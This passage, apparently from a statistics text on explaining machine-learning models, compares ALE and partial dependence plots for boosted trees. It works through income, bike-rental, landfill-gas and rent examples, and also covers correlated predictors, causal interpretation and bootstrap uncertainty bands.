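Apley's income model shows how to read the curves and the surface together. It uses 12 predictors to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Apley chose the number of trees, 6,000, by cross-validation and set the learning rate to 0.02. The interaction depth is 3, so each tree can combine up to three predictors. All the plots are on the log-odds scale.

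The age curve rises and falls gradually, with a peak at around 50. The decline comes from people who were over 50 in 1994, so it is not a forecast for someone who was 30 then. The curve also holds working hours and marital status fixed, although both tend to change as people grow older.

The education curve never falls from one level to the next. Its largest jumps are from an associate's degree to a bachelor's, from a bachelor's to a master's, and from a master's to a professional degree or doctorate. The curve for weekly hours rises until about 50 hours, most steeply between 30 and 50.

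On the interaction surface for age and hours, moving from 35 to 80 hours a week gives a rise of 0.3 at age 25 and a fall of 0.5 at age 75. Apley finds the total effect by adding the change in the hours curve. At age 75 the total is a rise of about 0.6, so longer hours still raise the predicted chance of a high income. The hours curve must therefore rise by about 1.1, which makes the total at age 25 a rise of about 1.4.

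| Change in log-odds from 35 to 80 hours | Age 25 | Age 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours curve | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Interaction surface | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Total | +1.4 | +0.6 |

The age curve is not needed because each person's age stays the same. The totals multiply the odds by about 4.1 at age 25 and 1.8 at age 75. If both people had a 10% probability at 35 hours, it would rise to about 31% for the 25-year-old and 17% for the 75-year-old.

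Apley suggests that 75-year-olds who work such long hours may be more likely to do so out of financial need, a hypothesis we can't test with the plot. The totals also leave out interactions between hours and the other ten predictors, so the effect could differ between a 75-year-old lawyer and a 75-year-old cleaner. The far corner of the surface needs particular caution because probably few 75-year-olds work 80 hours a week.

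For this model, the PD and ALE interaction plots were nearly identical, as were the curves. This agreement does not show that the model is right about incomes, because both methods use the same f. Computing the interaction took 15 seconds with ALE and 35 minutes with PD, even though the PD grid had only 20 points per predictor.

### A small main effect with a large interaction

A predictor can matter a great deal even when its main-effect curve is nearly flat. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) used a neural network with ten predictors to predict the logarithm of hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., using 17,333 hours of data from 2011 and 2012. ALE plots work the same way for this model as for boosted trees.

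The main effect of the working-day indicator had a standard deviation of only 0.090. About two thirds of days are working days, so this corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.19 between working and non-working days, or about 20% in predicted rentals. A measure that also includes interactions of every order gave 0.561, second only to hour of the day among the ten predictors.

Zhu and Apley found that working day interacted most strongly with hour. In the joint plot, rentals peak sharply in the morning and evening rush hours on working days, but not on other days. Working days must therefore raise the predictions at some hours and lower them at others, and the main effect of working day averages over both. The main-effect curve for hour is also misleading by itself, because it has rush-hour peaks that do not apply to weekends.

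The sizes of these effects are less certain than the pattern. The data code a day as non-working if it is a weekend or a holiday, so working day is completely determined by the day of the week and the holiday indicator, which are also in the model. ALE sets working day to both of its values and leaves the other two predictors unchanged, so one of the two predictions is always for an impossible day, such as a working Sunday. Narrow intervals normally limit extrapolation, but a predictor with two values has only one interval. Changing all three predictors together would be safer, for example by comparing an ordinary Wednesday with a Sunday.

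### How much the plots leave out

Even a full set of curves and two-predictor surfaces can miss interactions among three or more predictors. Zhu and Apley propose a statistic to measure how much is missing:

R² = 1 − Var[f(X) − f₂(X)] / Var[f(X)]

where f₂ is the mean prediction plus the main-effect curves of all predictors and the interaction surfaces of all pairs. The difference f(X) − f₂(X) contains the interactions of third and higher order. If R² is close to 1, these are negligible. If it is much lower, the plots are an incomplete description of f, however carefully someone reads them.

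This statistic resembles the usual R² but measures how well the plots reproduce the model's predictions, not how well the model predicts outcomes. It also depends on the scale of the predictions. A classifier with no interactions on the log-odds scale would have an R² of 1 on that scale but could have a lower one on the probability scale. The value could even be negative, because ALE does not choose its curves by least squares.

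Leaving the surfaces out of f₂ gives a similar measure for the curves alone. In the example with four kinds of flat, the predictions have a variance of 60,800 and the interaction has a variance of 1,600, so the curves alone would have an R² of 97%. But a high R² does not guarantee that the curves are right for every group. In this example, the rooms curve assigns 80 euros to a fourth room, although a fourth room adds nothing to the rent of a small flat.

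The calculation can be slow because 12 predictors form 66 pairs, and each pair's surface requires four predictions per observation, or about 8 million predictions in total for the income data. A low R² can also result from a coarse grid or from filling empty cells with values from their neighbours, so recomputing it with a different number of intervals is a useful check. The depth of the trees gives some guidance in advance, because trees with at most two levels of splits cannot produce third-order interactions, while XGBoost's default of six levels allows interactions among up to six predictors.

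### Landfill gas and the weather

Weather predictors are difficult to separate because many reflect the same conditions. In *Meteorology-driven Causal Nowcasting of Fugitive Landfill Emissions from Measured Coupling Timescales*, Pearce, Smith and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost models to classify the concentration of hydrogen sulphide downwind of a landfill as low, medium or high. They trained one model for each quarter of 2024, using 24 predictors that included wind speed, air pressure, time of day and a stagnation index (the share of the past two hours with wind below 1.5 metres per second). Across the year, the models classified 79.9% of 33,617 readings correctly. They computed the ALE curves from held-out data, using 20 quantile intervals.

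The curve for wind speed slopes downwards and the curve for stagnation rises steadily, which supports the conclusion that the models predict higher concentrations in calm air. Both directions make physical sense because wind dilutes the gas. They also match the raw readings, which averaged 11.8 micrograms per cubic metre in winds below 1 metre per second and 1.8 in winds above 5.

The curves do not show how much each predictor contributes in reality. The stagnation index is calculated from wind speed, so the wind speed curve describes a change in the current wind while the record of the past two hours stays the same, and it includes only part of the wind's influence. As Pearce and colleagues acknowledge, the physical, statistical and ALE analyses all use the same data, and they designed the model's predictors around the drivers found earlier. The agreement about wind is therefore weaker evidence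 than agreement between independent studies would be.

The heights of the curves are harder to interpret. Pearce and colleagues computed a probability curve for each class and describe the published curves as averages over the three classes. But the three probabilities always sum to 1, so a plain average of their ALE curves would be zero everywhere. The published curves are not zero, and Pearce and colleagues interpret positive values as a shift towards the medium and high classes. The curves must therefore be on some other scale, so readers can interpret only their direction and shape. A separate curve for the high class would have been clearer.

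Even on that curve, a rise of 10 percentage points would not mean that high readings became 10 percentage points more common. There were about 9.5 low readings for every high one, and the training gave extra weight to the rarer classes, which tends to inflate their predicted probabilities. Over the year, the models' predictions of high concentrations were right 1,914 times and wrong 2,395 times.

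The curve for air pressure is exactly zero in all four models because no tree splits on it. Yet in a separate analysis of the same site, pressure was among the strongest drivers. It improved predictions based on the gas's own recent values at every time scale from 15 minutes to 12 hours. Pearce and colleagues explain that the stagnation index already contains the relevant information about pressure. Refitting the models without the index could test this. The flat line describes f correctly, but it is not evidence that pressure is irrelevant at the landfill.

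The cosine of the time of day was the most influential predictor overall. Under the usual encoding, it is highest at midnight, lowest at noon, and the same at six in the morning and six in the evening. Its curve therefore averages over mornings and evenings and cannot show a daily profile. Time of day is a proxy for the still air that traps gas near the ground at night.

The results also depended on how the researchers defined the rate of temperature change. When they calculated it over a window centred on each reading, which included about three hours of future data, it was the most influential predictor in every season. When they used only past data, it ranked twelfth. The models' F₁ score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.608 across the classes with the centred window and 0.612 with the past-only window. The same physical quantity can therefore rank very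 differently in two models with similar F₁ scores.

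## When the curve still carries another predictor's influence

ALE removes a correlated predictor's own contribution to the prediction, but that predictor can still affect the curve in two ways. If it changes the size of the plotted predictor's effect, the curve bends as the mix of observations changes along the axis. If the fitted model assigns an effect of the correlated predictor to the plotted one, the curve includes that effect too.

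### A product of two correlated predictors

The simplest case of the first problem is the function f = x₁x₂, which has no term that depends on x₁ alone. Both predictors are standard normal, with correlation ρ. Raising x₁ by one unit adds x₂ to the prediction, so the prediction rises when x₂ is positive and falls when it is negative.

PD averages over the marginal distribution of X₂, which has a mean of 0:

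PD(x₁) = x₁ · E[X₂] = 0

The M plot and ALE use the conditional mean of X₂ at a given x₁, which is ρx₁. For the M plot, this gives x₁ · ρx₁ = ρx₁². The mean of x₁² is 1, so the centred M plot is

M(x₁) = ρ(x₁² − 1)

ALE starts from the derivative of f with respect to x₁, which is x₂. Among observations with X₁ = z, its average is ρz. Integrating ρz from z₀ to x₁ gives ½ρ(x₁² − z₀²), and centring gives

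ALE(x₁) = ½ρ(x₁² − 1)

The ALE curve is therefore a parabola half as high as the M plot, while the PD curve is flat. At a correlation of 0.9, the M plot rises by 3.6 between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2, and the ALE curve rises by 1.8.

The 2016 text by Apley gives the ALE result without the factor of ½, which would make it identical to the M plot. The 2019 revision, written with Jingyu Zhu, includes the factor. The revision is correct because a second-order ALE surface should have no main effects left in it. With the factor, the surface is x₁x₂ − ½ρ(x₁² + x₂²), and its slope in x₁ is x₂ − ρx₁, which averages zero at every value of x₁. Without the factor, the slope averages −ρx₁. Adding up the components does not reveal the error, because the mean, the two curves and the interaction surface sum to x₁x₂ in both versions.

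A more general formula from Grömping confirms this. For two normally distributed predictors and f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₁x₂, the ALE curve of x₂ is

ALE(x₂) = constant + [β₂ + β₃(μ₁ − μ₂σ₁₂/σ₂₂)] · x₂ + β₃σ₁₂/(2σ₂₂) · x₂²

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means, σ₂₂ is the variance of x₂ and σ₁₂ is the covariance. With β₃ = 1, the other coefficients and the means at 0, and variances of 1, only the constant and ½ρx₂² remain.

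### Is the bend a flaw?

In Grömping's example, f = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂, one more unit of x₂ changes f by −0.5 + 0.1x₁. When x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of −0.9, observations with a low x₂ usually have a high x₁, so the effect of x₂ is larger for them. The slope of the ALE curve for x₂ is 2.3 − 0.036x₂.

| Value of x₂ | Average x₁ at that value | ALE slope | PD slope | M plot slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
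| 40 | 13.6 | 0.86 | 0.50 | −0.94 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.66 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 0.14 | 0.50 | −2.38 |

For any single observation, f is linear in x₂. The ALE curve flattens as x₂ rises only because x₁ also changes along the axis, so the flattening does not indicate diminishing returns to x₂.

Grömping concludes that ALE is "conceptually flawed" whenever both correlations and interactions matter. Grömping argues that everyone rejects M plots because they average f over a changing mix of observations, and that ALE averages the changes in f in the same way. Part of the interaction then ends up in the main effect and is missing from the ALE interaction plot. PD has neither problem if the model is right everywhere. When f is a product of functions of single predictors, PD recovers the shape of each factor however correlated the predictors are, whereas ALE does so only if the factors are independent.

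Apley and Zhu had already defended this behaviour in their 2019 revision. They write that when predictors are dependent and interact strongly, it is unclear whether main effects mean anything. In the product example with a large positive ρ, the effect of x₁ mostly has the same sign as x₁, as in a quadratic, so the parabola is arguably more informative than PD's flat line. They call the debate "largely academic", since nobody should interpret main effects in isolation when there are strong interactions.

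The comparison with M plots overstates the similarity. Without the interaction, the ALE slope in Grömping's example would be constant and correct, while the M plot would still include the contribution of x₁. With the interaction, each ALE slope is still the right average for the observations at that point. At x₂ = 40, the average effect of one more unit is 0.86. The PD slope of 0.50 is the effect at x₁ = 10, but almost no observations with x₂ = 40 have x₁ near 10, because their x₁ values are centered around 13.6 with a standard deviation of only 0.87.

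Over longer distances, however, Grömping has a point. For an observation that starts at x₂ = 40 with x₁ = 13.6, raising x₂ to 60 adds 17.2 to the prediction, but the ALE curve rises by only 10, mostly in the first half. In their slides *Visualizing the effects of predictor variables in blackbox supervised learning models*, Apley and Zhu warn against reading an ALE curve as the effect of moving one predictor across its whole range, but many people read effect plots that way. Grömping also points out that main-effect plots usually come first in an analysis, so they should make sense before anyone has looked for interactions.

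The advice to look at interactions as well is sound but may not be enough. In the product example at a correlation of 0.9, the mean prediction and the two ALE curves together reproduce 98% of the variance of f, even though f is a pure interaction. The ALE interaction surface contains only the remaining 2%, so an analyst could easily dismiss it. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2, the mean and the curves add up to 3.6, close to the true value of 4. They also add up to 3.6 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, a combination that hardly ever occurs in the data, but f is −4 there.

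The reason is a simple identity:

x₁x₂ = ½(x₁² + x₂²) − ½(x₁ − x₂)²

When the predictors nearly coincide, the last term is small, and the product nearly equals a sum of two separate curves. The ALE curves then summarize f well for observations like those in the data, but poorly for observations that break the correlation. The flat PD lines correctly show that f has no separate main effects, but a reader who sees only those lines might think that neither predictor matters.

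Grömping's case for PD also assumes a model that extrapolates well, which tree models often don't. For the random forest whose PD curve was almost flat at a correlation of −0.9, the ALE curve rose at roughly the correct rate in the middle of the range. It fell slightly towards the ends, perhaps because there were too few observations there. Grömping suspects that the unwanted bend is weaker in such models because they tend to miss the interaction in corners without observations, but still doubts that ALE always estimates something reasonable.

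For a boosted tree model, the ALE curve is therefore the better guide to small changes near the data. Analysts should check its overall shape against the correlated predictors before describing it as a saturation, a threshold or an optimum.

### Different models with the same predictions

The second problem needs no interaction. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.99, and consider three possible fitted models.

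| Prediction function | Slope of the ALE curve of x₁ | Slope of the ALE curve of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| 2x₁ | 2 | 0 |
| 2x₂ | 0 | 2 |

The first two functions differ by x₂ − x₁, which has a variance of 0.02, while the predictions have a variance of about 4. With ordinary noise in the outcome, a test set might not distinguish the two. All three functions are additive, so ALE and PD both recover each one exactly. The data provide little evidence about which function is right, but they do determine the sum of the two slopes, which is 2 in every row.

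Boosted trees can also divide an effect between correlated predictors by range. Suppose a rent model includes two measurements of each flat's floor area, one by a surveyor and one by the landlord. One tree might add 200 euros if the surveyor's figure is above 50 square metres, and another might add 200 euros if the landlord's figure is above 100. The curve for the surveyor's figure then levels off at 50, and the curve for the landlord's figure is flat up to 100. Someone who saw only the first curve would conclude that space above 50 square metres adds nothing to the rent.

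Near-duplicates like these are easy to create. XGBoost's tutorial for R users adds two columns to a table of patients, one for age in rounded decades and one for whether the patient is over 30. According to the tutorial, both are highly correlated with age. The bike-rental data in Apley and Zhu's slides include both the actual temperature and the "feels-like" temperature. The ALE and PD curves for the feels-like temperature were very different, and Apley and Zhu consider the ALE curve more plausible. They may well be right, but a plausible curve doesn't show how much of the effect of warm weather the model should have attributed to each temperature.

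### How boosted trees divide the credit

Splitting on the surveyor's figures puts nearly all flats into the same two groups as splitting on the landlord's. XGBoost therefore calculates almost equal gains for the two splits, and which one it uses depends on a handful of flats.

A small difference in strength between two correlated splits can lead to a large difference in credit. A split's strength here is its covariance with the residuals. Suppose the strength is 100 for the surveyor's figure and 99 for the landlord's, the two splits have a correlation of 0.95, and there is no penalty on leaf values. At a learning rate of 0.3, the first tree uses the surveyor's figure and reduces its strength by 30, to 70. It also reduces the strength of the landlord's figure by 0.95 · 30 = 28.5, to 70.5, so the next tree uses the landlord's figure. If trees kept splitting at these two places until nothing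 was left to fit, the surveyor's figure would get about 60% of the credit.

If the landlord's figure had started at 95 instead of 99, it would be at 66.5 after the first tree, still below the surveyor's 70. It would stay below however many trees followed, and the surveyor's figure would get all of the credit. A few unusual flats in the training data could make this difference.

XGBoost's settings also affect how the credit is divided between the two figures. With `colsample_bytree` at 0.5, each tree can use only a random half of the predictors. In about half of the trees, exactly one of the two figures is available, and the tree has to use it even if the other would give a larger gain, so the credit is spread more evenly. When XGBoost samples columns or rows, the random seed determines which ones each tree receives. By default it uses all of them, so changing the seed normally changes nothing,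 and identical curves from several seeds are then no evidence that the data support this division of the credit.

When two predictors are exact duplicates, splitting on either gives the same gain. According to an answer in the course forum thread *Collinearity and Gradient Boosted Machines*, histogram-based boosting in the Python library scikit-learn always picks the predictor it examines first. The library's other tree methods pick at random, so each predictor should receive half of the importance. In the histogram version, column order could therefore determine which of the two has a flat ALE curve.

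In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) measured how much such choices matter in XGBoost. They simulated 5,000 observations with 50 predictors in ten groups of five. The outcome depended on the group averages, so the five members of each group contributed equally. They measured a predictor's importance by the average size of its SHAP values, which are its shares of the difference between each prediction and the average prediction.

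One experiment, with a correlation of 0.9 within groups, combined seven datasets with seven model seeds and explained the best of 30 tuned models each time. The model seed accounted for 40.6% of the variance in importance and the dataset for 37.6%, so training another model on the same data changed the importance values about as much as collecting new data. Averaging the importance over several independently trained models reduced the seed's share to 16.2%.

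Caraker and colleagues attribute this to what they call first-mover bias, in which the predictor that a tree happens to split on first keeps a slight advantage in the residuals, and this advantage grows over many trees. As evidence, they report that importance became more concentrated within a group as they added trees to a single model, but not when they averaged independent models with the same total number of trees. A single model of about 15,000 trees also gave the least consistent rankings.

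The cause of the instability is less certain than the instability itself. In the calculation with the two floor areas, the first split weakened the predictor it used more than the other one, which put that predictor at a disadvantage. The model with 15,000 trees also had a higher typical error than the tuned single model (0.733 against 0.613). Overfitting could therefore explain at least part of the growing concentration, because a model that fits noise will also fit accidental differences between near-duplicate predictors.

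*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of correlated predictors can agree with the model, stay the same after retraining, and place every predictor above or below every other. In the proof, two equally good models put x₁ and x₂ in opposite orders. A ranking that places one above the other must then either change between models or contradict one of them. The only way to avoid both is to declare a tie.

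The paper reports that rankings of correlated predictors can flip in up to half of all retrainings, and that rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. ALE curves may be more stable than rankings, because two predictors of nearly equal importance can swap ranks after a tiny change in f. But the logic of the proof also applies to the curves, because curves that describe each fitted model correctly must differ when the models divide credit differently between the predictors.

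### Missing causes and indirect effects

Even if the model divides credit correctly among its predictors, an ALE curve may not show what an intervention would do. Zhu and Apley use the history of scurvy as an example. A model that predicted scurvy from citrus consumption alone would suggest that citrus prevents the disease. But boiled citrus juice did not protect sailors, because boiling degrades the vitamin C that prevents scurvy. Since the model had no predictor for vitamin C, the citrus curve included its effect, and no comparison among the model's predictors could have revealed this.

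In a model of rents, if new buildings have larger flats and higher rents, and the data do not include the age of the building, the curve for floor area will contain part of the premium for new buildings. An owner who extends an old flat will not receive that part.

A mediator, a variable through which a cause has part of its effect, leads to a different error. The number of rooms is a mediator when an extension adds both space and a room. In the earlier rent example, moving from the smallest size band to the middle one adds 200 euros, and a second room adds another 100. An extension that does both raises the rent by 300 euros, but the curve for floor area shows only 200 because ALE keeps the number of rooms fixed. Removing the number of rooms from the model would add the missing 100 euros to the curve, but it would also add the effects of rooms that have nothing to do with extensions.

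Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives*, a talk about Apley and Zhu's article on ALE, sets out when the curves do have a causal meaning. The PD formula is the same as the standard adjustment for confounders, which are common causes of the predictor and the outcome. The ALE formula corresponds to a natural direct effect, meaning the effect of a cause when its mediators stay at the values they would have had without the change. For a predictor that is either 0 or 1, Zhao writes this as

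E[f(1, X₂) − f(0, X₂) | X₁ = 0]

which is the average change in the prediction if everyone at 0 switched to 1 and kept their own X₂. (Software that averages over both groups estimates a somewhat different quantity if there is an interaction.)

Each reading needs assumptions about how the predictors affect each other, even if the only outcome is the model's prediction. For PD, changing x₁ must not change x₂. For ALE, x₁ may influence x₂, but the two must not have a common cause. Floor area and number of rooms fail this condition, because an architect who designs for families increases both. If the outcome is the actual rent, there must also be no missing causes of the kind described above, and f must be accurate.

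Zhao gives an example in which no plot of f could reveal the effect of changing x₁. Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and let f = x₂. The curve for x₁ is correctly flat. But if x₂ is itself the product of x₁ and a third random sign, the data have the same distribution and f is unchanged, yet changing x₁ reverses the sign of x₂ and so of the prediction. A flat curve therefore does not prove that an intervention on x₁ would have no effect.

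Zhao concludes that explanations of black-box models are really meaningful only when they are causal. Zhu and Apley aim only to describe how each predictor enters f mathematically, which they consider useful in itself, if only to suggest what to study next. It is useful for someone auditing a model to know that f ignores x₁, whatever effect x₁ has in the world, but it would be a mistake to report that result as advice on what to change.

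### Checks, from cheapest to most expensive

The following checks can detect interactions with correlated predictors and credit shared between predictors, but they can't detect missing causes. The first two use the existing model, the third requires fitting new models, and the last changes what the plot describes.

The analyst computes second-order ALE for the plotted predictor paired with each predictor strongly correlated with it. As the product example showed, the finished surface can be small even when the interaction has bent the main-effect curve, so it is better to examine the four-corner differences before subtracting the main effects. For f = x₁x₂ and cells 0.5 wide in both directions, every difference is 0.25, whatever the correlation. If the average differences are negligible in all occupied cells, the correlated predictor hardly changes the effect of the plotted one within the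 data, so it cannot be bending the curve. A coarse grid works best for trees.

**Stratified PD.** If there is an interaction, Grömping recommends dividing the observations into groups by the correlated predictor, for instance into quarters, and drawing a separate PD curve for each group. Each curve covers only the values of the plotted predictor that occur in its group, which limits extrapolation. The mix of observations stays the same along each curve, whereas in an M plot it would change.

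For Grömping's function at a correlation of −0.9, stratifying by x₁ gives four straight lines with slopes of about 0.25, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.75. These lines don't have the ALE curve's bend, and their different slopes show the interaction. With the random forest, whose overall PD curve was nearly flat, the curves rose in the top three quarters of x₁ and fell slightly in the bottom quarter, so stratifying recovered the direction of the effect in three of the four groups.

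In the fuel economy data, Grömping stratified the curve for engine displacement by horsepower. Predicted fuel economy fell as displacement rose, most steeply among the least powerful cars and hardly at all among the most powerful. The curve for the most powerful group began with a steeper fall that the data do not really support, so each group still needs a check for sparse regions. Stratifying by one predictor may also reduce the influence of others, since cars of similar horsepower tend to have similar weights. But if two predictors are almost perfectly correlated, each group covers too short a range for its curve to be of much use.

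Computing a PD curve for each group takes many predictions, but ALE can approximate these curves with fewer. The analyst shuffles the plotted predictor's values within each group, which removes its correlation with the other predictors there, and computes an ALE curve from the shuffled data. The result approximates the group's PD curve, including any errors from extrapolation.

The analyst refits the model with the same settings, first without the correlated predictor and then without the plotted one, and compares the curves with those from the full model. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, the remaining predictor would have a slope between 1.98 and 2 after refitting, whichever of the three formulas had produced the outcome. A slope of 1 for that predictor in the full model means the model had split the effect between the two predictors, while a slope of 0 means it had assigned the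 whole effect to the other one.

By design, the refitted curve includes the influence of the missing predictor, just as a regression with an omitted variable does, so it is not a corrected version of the original. Accuracy can remain stable even if the missing predictor was relevant. Zhu and Apley note that leaving out one of two highly correlated predictors typically does little harm, because the other takes its place. In this example, the model would lose at most 2% of the variance it had explained. A clear loss of accuracy means that each predictor contains information the other lacks, so the trees had some basis in the data for separating their effects.

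**Grouping near-duplicates.** If the refits show that two predictors are interchangeable, it makes more sense to ask about them together. The simplest solution is to keep one of them, or their average, and train the model again. If the model has to stay as it is, the analyst can move both predictors at once. For an observation in interval k, the local effect becomes

f(z_k, xᵢ₂ + z_k − xᵢ₁) − f(z_{k−1}, xᵢ₂ + z_{k−1} − xᵢ₁)

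with any other predictors left alone. Both values shift by the same amount, so the difference between them stays as it was in the data. (If one floor area is in square metres and the other in square feet, they have to be converted to the same unit first.) For x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 2x₂, this joint curve has a slope of 2 in every case. Moving the predictors separately could also take an observation outside the data envelope even with fairly narrow intervals, because near-duplicates leave so little room between them.

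*The Attribution Impossibility*, by Caraker and colleagues, also suggests averaging importance over 25 or more independently trained models and reporting interchangeable predictors as tied. ALE curves can be averaged the same way. Because ALE uses only differences, averages and sums, the averaged curve is exactly the ALE curve of a model that averages the predictions, provided the data and intervals are the same. For the three formulas above, it would have a slope of 1 for each predictor. However, the averaged curve describes the combined model. A single model in use may still rely on only one of the two predictors, and it matters which one if the landlord's figure is later missing or wrong.

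## Measuring how stable a curve is

Training several models also shows how much an ALE curve changes from one fit to the next. The curve can change because a new sample of observations gives different average local effects, even with the same model, or because a new training set gives a different model. An analyst who measures only the first kind of change may draw a narrow band around a curve that would look quite different after retraining.

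### Four sources of error

In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß and colleagues compare an estimated ALE curve with the ALE curve of the true function, which gives the average outcome at every combination of predictor values. At any point on the curve, the mean squared error over repeated training and estimation is

(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

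Model bias is the error that remains after averaging over all the models that the same procedure might fit. For PD, it is the average error in the predictions. For ALE, it is the accumulated average error in the local effects, so the curves have model bias if the procedure always underestimates the difference between small and large flats, but not if it always predicts 50 euros too little for every flat.

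Estimation bias in ALE comes from empty intervals and from wide ones, which average over observations far from where the prediction changes. In the earlier example with nine observations, the third tree's step added 2 to the curve. With a single interval from 0 to 8, the same step would add 1.67, because the average would include all nine observations instead of the three near the step. Collecting more data without narrowing the intervals does not remove this bias.

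Model variance is the variation in the curve from one training set to another. Heiß and colleagues prove that, after k intervals, the model variance of an ALE curve is at most k times the sum of the average variances of the local effects in those intervals. The actual variance can be much lower because errors in neighbouring intervals may cancel. If one model has a step at 48 square metres and another has it at 52, the local effects around 50 differ, but the curves can still have the same height at 60.

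Estimation variance is how much a curve varies when the model is fixed and only the observations used to compute the curve change. It includes the sum of per-interval variances from the discussion of sparse regions and the random variation in how many observations fall in each interval. For local effects of a given variance, ALE's estimation variance with n observations and K equally filled intervals is proportional to K/n, while PD's is proportional to 1/n.

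### Training rows or held-out rows

Analysts disagree about whether to compute effect plots from training rows or held-out rows. Held-out rows are independent of the model, so if no interval is empty, the only estimation bias comes from interval width. Training rows can add other bias, but there are usually more of them.

To find out which matters more, Heiß and colleagues simulated data from three functions:

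- x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, with normally distributed predictors and a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂;
- 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − ½)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅, a standard benchmark with independent predictors;
- √(x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂)), a physics formula for the interference of two waves, also with independent predictors.

Each dataset also had two predictors with no effect, and the standard deviation of the noise was a fifth of the signal's. The models were XGBoost and a generalized additive model (GAM), which here summed smooth curves for single predictors and smooth surfaces for pairs. Each model had a tuned version and a version with settings chosen to overfit.

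The researchers drew each curve in three ways, using datasets of 1,250 or 10,000 observations. They trained the model on all the rows and computed the curve from the same rows, trained it on 80% and computed the curve from the other 20%, or averaged the five curves from five-fold cross-validation, each computed from the fold held out from its model's training. They repeated everything 30 times.

For the first function and 1,250 observations, the tuned XGBoost model's ALE curve for x₁ had a mean squared error of 0.016 with training rows, 0.032 with cross-validation and 0.047 with validation rows. Empty intervals probably explain much of the difference. The 100 grid points were at fixed quantiles of the population, so 250 validation rows would leave about eight intervals empty on average, while 1,250 rows would leave almost none. The tuned GAM, which can represent this function closely, had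 a bias of 0.081 with 250 validation rows but only 0.004 with 2,000.

At 10,000 observations, the bias for the tuned XGBoost model was 0.054 with either training or validation rows and 0.056 with cross-validation. For the overfitting version, it was 0.035 with training rows and 0.042 with validation rows. Using training rows therefore added no noticeable bias. This is plausible because ALE, unlike permutation importance, does not use the outcomes. Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows after a predictor is shuffled, and errors are misleadingly small in the training data.

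The next table shows the variances for x₁ in the second function, with XGBoost and 1,250 observations. The true curve rises by about 7 units.

| Curve and model | Source of variance | Training rows | Validation rows | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, tuned | Model | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| ALE, tuned | Estimation | 0.011 | 0.074 | 0.015 |
| ALE, overfitting | Model | 0.429 | 1.520 | 0.085 |
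| ALE, overfitting | Estimation | 0.596 | 3.140 | 0.573 |
| PD, tuned | Model | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| PD, tuned | Estimation | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| PD, overfitting | Model | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.043 |
| PD, overfitting | Estimation | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.003 |

With validation rows, estimation accounts for 79% of the variance of the tuned model's ALE curve but 14% of the variance of its PD curve. Cross-validation helps the overfitting model most, since averaging five fits reduces the model variance of its ALE curve from 0.429 to 0.085. For the tuned model, cross-validation and training rows give similar total variances (0.030 and 0.034).

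ALE also improved more than PD with additional data. When the total number of observations rose from 1,250 to 10,000, the mean squared error with validation rows fell by a factor of 8.5 for the tuned model's ALE curve and 5.3 for its PD curve.

Heiß and colleagues conclude that using training rows is safe and often preferable, but that cross-validation is safer when a model may be overfitting. The comparison slightly favours training rows because that strategy also trains the model on all the data instead of 80%, though an analyst with a fixed dataset faces the same choice. The simulations cover only a few predictors and two kinds of model, and for some ALE curves the estimate of estimation variance exceeded the total variance, which is impossible for the true values. Each model also kept the same settings in all 30 repetitions, so the model variance excludes variation from tuning.

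### A band for one model and a band for the procedure

A bootstrap imitates new samples by drawing n rows from the data with replacement, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (Okoli, 2024) describes two versions for ALE. The data-only bootstrap keeps the same model and recomputes the curve from each resample, while the full-model bootstrap also retrains the model on each resample. At each point, the band runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the bootstrapped curves.

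Both versions take the interval ends from the original data and keep them fixed, because each resample has its own quantiles and curves with different intervals cannot be combined point by point. An interval with few observations can still be empty in some resamples. This happens in about 37% of resamples if the interval holds one observation, and in fewer than 1% if it holds five.

In the data-only version, the model and intervals are fixed, so each observation's local effect is the same in every resample. The analyst can therefore compute the effects once and resample them, and a thousand resamples require no more predictions than a single curve.

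The Python package PyALE uses a formula based on the t distribution, which Okoli rejects because there is no reason to assume that ALE values follow that distribution. Another package, ALEPython, recomputes the curve repeatedly, by default from only 10% of the rows each time. These curves have a standard deviation about three times that of the full-data curve, so the band is too wide for the full-data curve unless the analyst rescales it.

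Okoli's analysis of average mathematics scores at 160 schools shows the difference between the two bootstraps. Most of the bands were narrow when the GAM was held fixed. Refitting it generally made them much wider, and the apparent effects of several predictors were no longer clear. In the table above, the tuned XGBoost model's ALE curve from training rows has a standard deviation of about 0.10 from estimation alone and 0.18 with model variance included. A band for the fixed model would therefore be a little over half as wide as one that included retraining.

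For a model without interactions, the fixed-model band has almost no width, because resampling changes only the centring. The band would be just as thin whether the model was trained on 50 flats or 50,000.

A fixed-model band is still right for an auditor who wants to know what a particular lender's model does across its applicants. A researcher who wants to know whether floor area affects rents as the curve suggests needs the refit band, because a different sample of flats would have produced a different model.

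*Package 'ale'*, Okoli's manual for the R package, recommends the data-only bootstrap for models developed with cross-validation and refitting for the rest. As a rough guide, Okoli considers most datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows too small to set aside test data. But careful tuning does not eliminate model variance, which still made up about two thirds of the total variance for the tuned XGBoost curve computed from training rows. Even a well-validated model therefore needs refits if the claim is about the population.

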